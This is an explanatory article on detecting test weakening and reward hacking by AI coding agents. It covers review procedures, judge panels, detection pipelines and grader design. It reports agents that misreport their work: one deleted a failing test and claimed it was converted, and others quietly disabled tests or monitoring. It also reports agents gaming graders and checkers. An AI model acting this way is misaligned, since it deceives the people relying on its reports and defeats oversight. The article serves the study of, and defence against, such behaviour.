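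These rates are low partly because a case counted as severe only if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences. A language model applied this definition, and Zhang refined the model's instructions mainly to avoid false accusations in severe cases. The rates also cover statements about any part of the work, so they don't measure how often agents misdescribe test edits.

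One of Zhang's examples of overselling is an agent that deleted a test and reported it as converted. In its reasoning, recorded in the session log, the agent named the test and noted that the test had been failing and that the agent had removed it. A moment later, its summary for the user listed 16 conversions in the file that had contained the test. A user who read only the summary would have had to compare the files to find the deletion, which was immediately visible to anyone with access to the reasoning.

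Zhang also measured how often agents weakened monitoring or review without permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. In some of these, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so. So an agent's reasoning can reveal a problem that its report leaves out, but the agent may not act on the good intentions it states there.

An honest explanation can still be wrong. The agent behind edit D might sincerely write that it updated two tests to match the new delivery fee. The code, tests and explanation would all agree, but only because they came from the same misreading of the task, so their agreement isn't evidence that the fee should be 6.

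The explanation is still useful because a reviewer can check its assumption that there is a new delivery fee, which the task description doesn't mention. Checking is easier if the reviewer requires the agent to quote the part of the task that calls for each new expected value. The agent can quote the sentence that raises the threshold to 60 for edit A, but the task has no sentence that supports the new value for an order of 20 in edit D.

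## Combining the checks into a verdict

A reviewer can catch edit D only by comparing it with the task description, but comparing every test edit with its task takes a lot of time. The quicker checks can reduce the number of edits that need this comparison and show the reviewer which behaviour to ask about.

### A procedure in order of cost

1. Compare the assertions. This takes seconds and doesn't run any code. If every old assertion is still there unchanged, and no marker, fixture, helper or configuration has changed either, the edit needs no further check for weakening.
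2. Look for a link between each remaining test and the changed production code, using direct calls first and coverage where those find nothing. An edit without a link needs a reason from outside the code, such as a flaky test.
3. Run the old and new tests on the old and new code. Record which old tests the change broke, and whether the edited tests fail on the old code for a relevant reason.
4. If an edit loosened or removed a check, mutate the code that the test runs and list the mutants that only the old tests kill.
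5. Compare the results with the original request. The reader, who may be a person or a language model, looks at each new expected value, each broken test and each lost mutant, and asks whether the request permits it.

Every edit that gets past the first step should also reach the last one, even when the early results look good. Stopping once an edited test fails on the old code and no mutants are lost, for example, would approve edit D. By the last step, the question is usually narrow, such as whether the request permits free delivery on an order of 55.

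| Verdict | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | The request supports each new expectation and permits everything that the tests have stopped rejecting |
| Weakening | The edit gave up a check, and the edited tests now pass on a specific program that does something the request doesn't permit |
| Wrong expectation | The edited test rejects behaviour that the request calls for or leaves as it was |
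| Unclear | The request leaves the value open, the runs allow no comparison, or the old test may have been wrong from the start |

In this table, "weakening" also covers very loose replacements, such as a test that accepts any cost above 0 when the correct cost is 55. The strict definition excludes them, but they need the same repair.

The four edits to the shipping tests give these results:

| Check | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D |
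|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion comparison | one replaced | one loosened | one removed | two replaced |
| Link to changed code | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Old tests that fail on the new code | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 and 20 |
| Edited suite on the old code | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Mutants killed, out of five | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Original request | supports 5 for an order of 55 | rules out free delivery at 55, which the tests accept | rules out free delivery at 55, which the tests accept | gives no reason for a fee of 6 |
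| Verdict | legitimate | weakening | weakening | wrong expectation |

The checks that don't use the request expose edits B and C but give edit D the same kind of result as edit A. The only difference is that edit D affects two tests, which is a good reason to ask about the order of 20.

### Base rates and shared errors

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 test edits are weakenings, and that an assertion comparison flags 90% of the weakenings and 5% of the 980 legitimate edits. It then flags 18 weakenings and 49 legitimate edits, for a precision of 18/67, or 27%.

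Suppose a second check then examines those 67 edits and flags 90% of the weakenings and 10% of the innocent edits. On average, 16.2 weakenings and 4.9 innocent edits remain flagged, so precision rises to 77%. But the two checks together catch only 81% of the weakenings.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that an edit is a weakening start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and each check multiplies them by its recall divided by its false alarm rate:

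(1/49) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.90/0.10) ≈ 3.3

Odds of 3.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 77%. Halving the first check's false alarm rate would double the odds, while raising its recall to 100% would increase them by only a ninth.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the checks make their errors independently, that is, if an innocent edit that sets off one check is no more likely than other innocent edits to set off the other. Checks for looseness are often not independent. For example, the relaxed search test sets off assertion comparison, cross-version runs and mutation testing because all three detect the same looseness.

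Suppose 30 of the 49 innocent edits are justified relaxations like this one, and the second check is a cross-version run that flags any edited test that passes on both versions. It flags all 30 and about 2 of the other 19, so the precision is only 34%, even if the run flags 10% of innocent edits overall.

Using several language models as judges has a similar weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

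*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, *ρ* was 0.56, so the panel was worth about 1.4 judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one.

Neither experiment involved test edits, so the exact figures may not carry over. Mixing stronger and weaker models isn't a simple remedy either. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six frontier ones, the panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. For test edits, a second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence from the first. For example, if the first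 check compares the tests, the second can use the original request.

### Broad rules followed by a judge

Kim and colleagues looked for reward hacking by their agent, FrogNano, using rules that take little compute and a judge that takes more. The agent worked on SWE-bench Verified tasks and could edit any file, run any command and use the network. The rules searched the agent's commands and their output, its submitted changes and its claims of success, and selected 546 of 2,499 runs (21.8%).

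A language model then classified each selected run as "hack", "clean" or "unclear", based on the agent's patch, the reference patch and a list of the test files that the grader would overwrite. It had to quote evidence for any "hack" verdict. It was told that most selected runs would be innocent and that a false accusation is worse than an abstention. It confirmed 31 runs as hacks, 5.7% of those selected and 1.2% of all runs.

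These figures cover every kind of reward hacking, not just test edits, and they depend on the judge being right. They also leave out any hacks among the 1,953 runs that the rules didn't select.

The pipeline has 17 codes for different behaviours. Eleven can lead to a verdict of "hack", and the rest only select runs for review or record other problems. The codes most relevant to tests separate an attempt from an edit that could affect the score:

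| What the agent did | How the pipeline treats it |
|---|---|
| Edited a file that the hidden tests also change | Reason for review only |
| Weakened a test in a file that the grader overwrites | Hack, but unable to affect the score |
| Weakened a test in a file that the grader leaves alone | Hack that could affect the score |
| Added a skip or expected-failure marker to an existing test | Hack, with its effect judged separately |
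| Changed how the test framework finds or runs tests | Hack, with its effect judged separately |
| Wrote a new test that cannot fail | Reporting problem, not a hack by itself |

The most common confirmed behaviour was weakening a test that the grader would overwrite. The pipeline labels a behaviour "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score, but doesn't measure whether it did.

Kim and colleagues also report a majority vote by three language models, which agreed on 93.02% of hack judgments. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more judges, was 0.746. Since models can share errors, their agreement doesn't show that the judgments were correct.

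*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with deliberately broad text patterns first and Claude Sonnet 5 as the final judge. Gabor and colleagues found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and that adding held-out tests, which the agent never sees, improved detection only slightly. But their programming-competition problems specify the required behaviour much more fully than most pull requests do.

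### Figures that do not match

The reported attempt rates for FrogNano are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues say in the main text that the rules flagged 21.3% of runs and the judges confirmed 2.5%, but they do not make clear whether the 2.5% is of the flagged runs or of all runs. The 31 confirmed runs match neither reading. A figure caption also gives an attempt rate of 3.07%, while the main text puts it at or below 3.0%.

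The 3.07% can't be a share of the 2,499 runs, because 76 runs would be 3.04% and 77 would be 3.08%. It would fit 46 of 1,500 runs, three for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the paper doesn't give that count, so the figures can't be reconciled from what was published.

The main text's claim that no tasks were solved through hacking also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which presents one run as a confirmed effective case. In that run, the agent was fixing a bug in Django, a Python web framework, and downloaded the official fix from GitHub. It submitted the same code, with different capitalization in a comment, and received full reward. The example might come from a different analysis, but its label places it in the last round of training, the same round the appendix covers.

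The agent in that example didn't edit any tests, so restoring the test files would not have stopped it. The contradiction also doesn't change the conclusion that weakened tests in overwritten files can't raise the score, however many there are.

### What a wrong verdict costs in review and in training

A reviewer can work with a precision of 27%. At five minutes per edit, the reviewer can read the 67 flagged edits in less than six hours and find 18 of the 20 weakenings, while reading all 1,000 edits would take 83 hours. If an edit is unclear, the reviewer can ask whoever requested the change.

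In training, a false alarm lowers the reward for correct work, and usually nobody reviews it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concludes that the pattern of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without errors. Errors are more dangerous when they depend on something the model can learn to do or avoid.

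*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding known faults to a perfect checker of arithmetic answers. One faulty checker rejected correct answers written in a common format. The models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect checker. Another accepted any answer containing the word "python", and one model learned to write something that looked like code and give an arbitrary number as its result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

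Unlike giving up a format, giving up legitimate test updates would do lasting harm. Suppose the grader replaces all test files before scoring, and training subtracts 1 from the reward for each flagged test edit. A legitimate update can't raise the score directly, because the grader discards it. With a false alarm rate of 5%, each legitimate update lowers the reward by 0.05 on average. Unless updating tests helps the agent find mistakes in its own code, its best strategy is never to edit them. Lowering the false alarm rate weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it unless the rate reaches zero.

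*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* found that agents already miss many stale tests. An agent trained to avoid test edits would probably leave even more of them unchanged, but this is a prediction, since Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of automatic checks on agents' work.

A blanket penalty can still make sense if the agent's job never includes changing tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a repair agent that may edit only source code. The agent gets no reward if it edits a test, and 0.1 for a usable patch that fails the chosen test. This rule doesn't have to distinguish updates from weakenings, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that also maintains tests.

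For that kind of agent, training should reward good updates as well as penalize bad ones. If a reference patch exists, the trainer can require an updated test to pass on the patched code and fail on the old code. Edit A's tests meet both requirements, but edit B's pass on the old code and edit D's fail on the patched code. Justified relaxations, such as the one in the search test, need an exception.

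### Separate labels for bad fixes and weakened tests

A single label for "bad test edit" would treat edits B and D as the same mistake. It is better to label the code and the tests separately:

| | The tests are still strict | The tests gave up a check |
|---|---|---|
| The code is right | Edit A | Edits B and C |
| The code is wrong | Edit D | A wrong fee, with a test loosened to accept it |

Edit D requires correcting both the production code and the tests, while edits B and C need only a better test. In training, edit D already loses its reward when the grader's own test for an order of 20 fails. Penalizing it further for hacking would treat a misread task as an attempt to hide a failure. If edit D is labeled as hacking, a detector trained on these labels may also learn that replacing one exact value with another is suspicious, and then wrongly flag edit A.

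The boundary is hard to judge when the code itself may be a shortcut. Kim and colleagues ask whether a patch repairs the general fault or only avoids the reported example. They don't count it as a hack just because it differs from the reference. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models tended to classify degenerate solutions as poor engineering instead of reward hacking, even when given more specific instructions. If motive has its own label, such a mistake about it doesn't have to change the verdict on the code or the tests.

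### Leaving an edit undecided

A reviewer can ask about an unclear edit, but a training system has to decide what reward the run gets. Penalizing unclear edits adds false alarms, and accepting them may teach the agent to make edits that are hard to judge. Leaving the run out avoids both problems but gives the agent less practice on tasks where tests have to change. Leaving it out may still be the best option if people regularly read a sample of the omitted runs and track whether the share of omitted runs grows.

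Agents can also leave the decision to somebody else. In Gomez's experiment, the tool for reporting defective tests alone reduced reward hacking from 23.6% to 15.0%, and the written policy alone reduced it to 9.7%. Of the 154 reports the agents filed, 153 correctly described the defect.

Those reports may be unusually accurate, because every problem where agents had the tool did have a defective test. The experiment couldn't measure how often an agent would blame a sound test for its own mistake. Agents were also told that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the effect doesn't come from the tool alone.

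### Restoring the tests before grading

A grader can keep most test edits from affecting the score by discarding them. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI infrastructure, applies the agent's patch to a copy of the project in a separate container. It then replaces the whole test directory with the developers' version from after the change.

Replacing individual files takes more care. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a grader that, after the agent exits, restores every test file the hidden tests will change and deletes any file the agent created under a name the hidden tests need. If the test framework then finds no tests to run, the grader records a failure, because an empty run could otherwise look like a success.

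Restoring only the files that the hidden tests change leaves weakened tests in other files in place during grading. Edits to shared helpers and test settings outside the test directory can cause the same problem.

The grader also needs the original version of tests that the task doesn't affect and an updated version of those it does. If the reward came from the original shipping tests, every correct solution would fail, and the agent would have an incentive to add a special case for an order of 55. Benchmarks can take the updated tests from the developers' own change, but in everyday work somebody still has to write and approve them.

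Running the original tests is still useful in review, as long as reviewers don't treat a failure as a verdict. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on projects with an outdated instruction file. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to follow the file in 20 of 80 runs. The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when researchers restored them. In one, the agent had replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain text, so the tests could no longer import it. The failures were a useful warning because the file was out of date. If the file had described what the maintainers wanted, the same failures would have meant that the tests were obsolete.

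### Why a fixed check can stop working

A detector's error rates can change during training because the model's output changes. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. Accuracy measured before training may therefore be a poor predictor of the detector's later performance.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues more generally that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep updating their checks. Every check is only a proxy for what somebody wanted, and a model may find the places where the two differ as training continues.

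The team did this with a monitor that penalized suspicious shortcuts. After each period of training, a reviewing agent read a sample of runs, and the team added recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list. Runs that passed while triggering the monitor became rare, and more runs passed without triggering it. However, the team used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts and to measure the results, so a passing run with a shortcut the monitor missed would have counted as a clean success.

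To check that a detector of weakened tests still works, people should label a new sample of the current model's edits from time to time. The sample should include edits the detector didn't flag, because flagged edits alone can't show what it misses.
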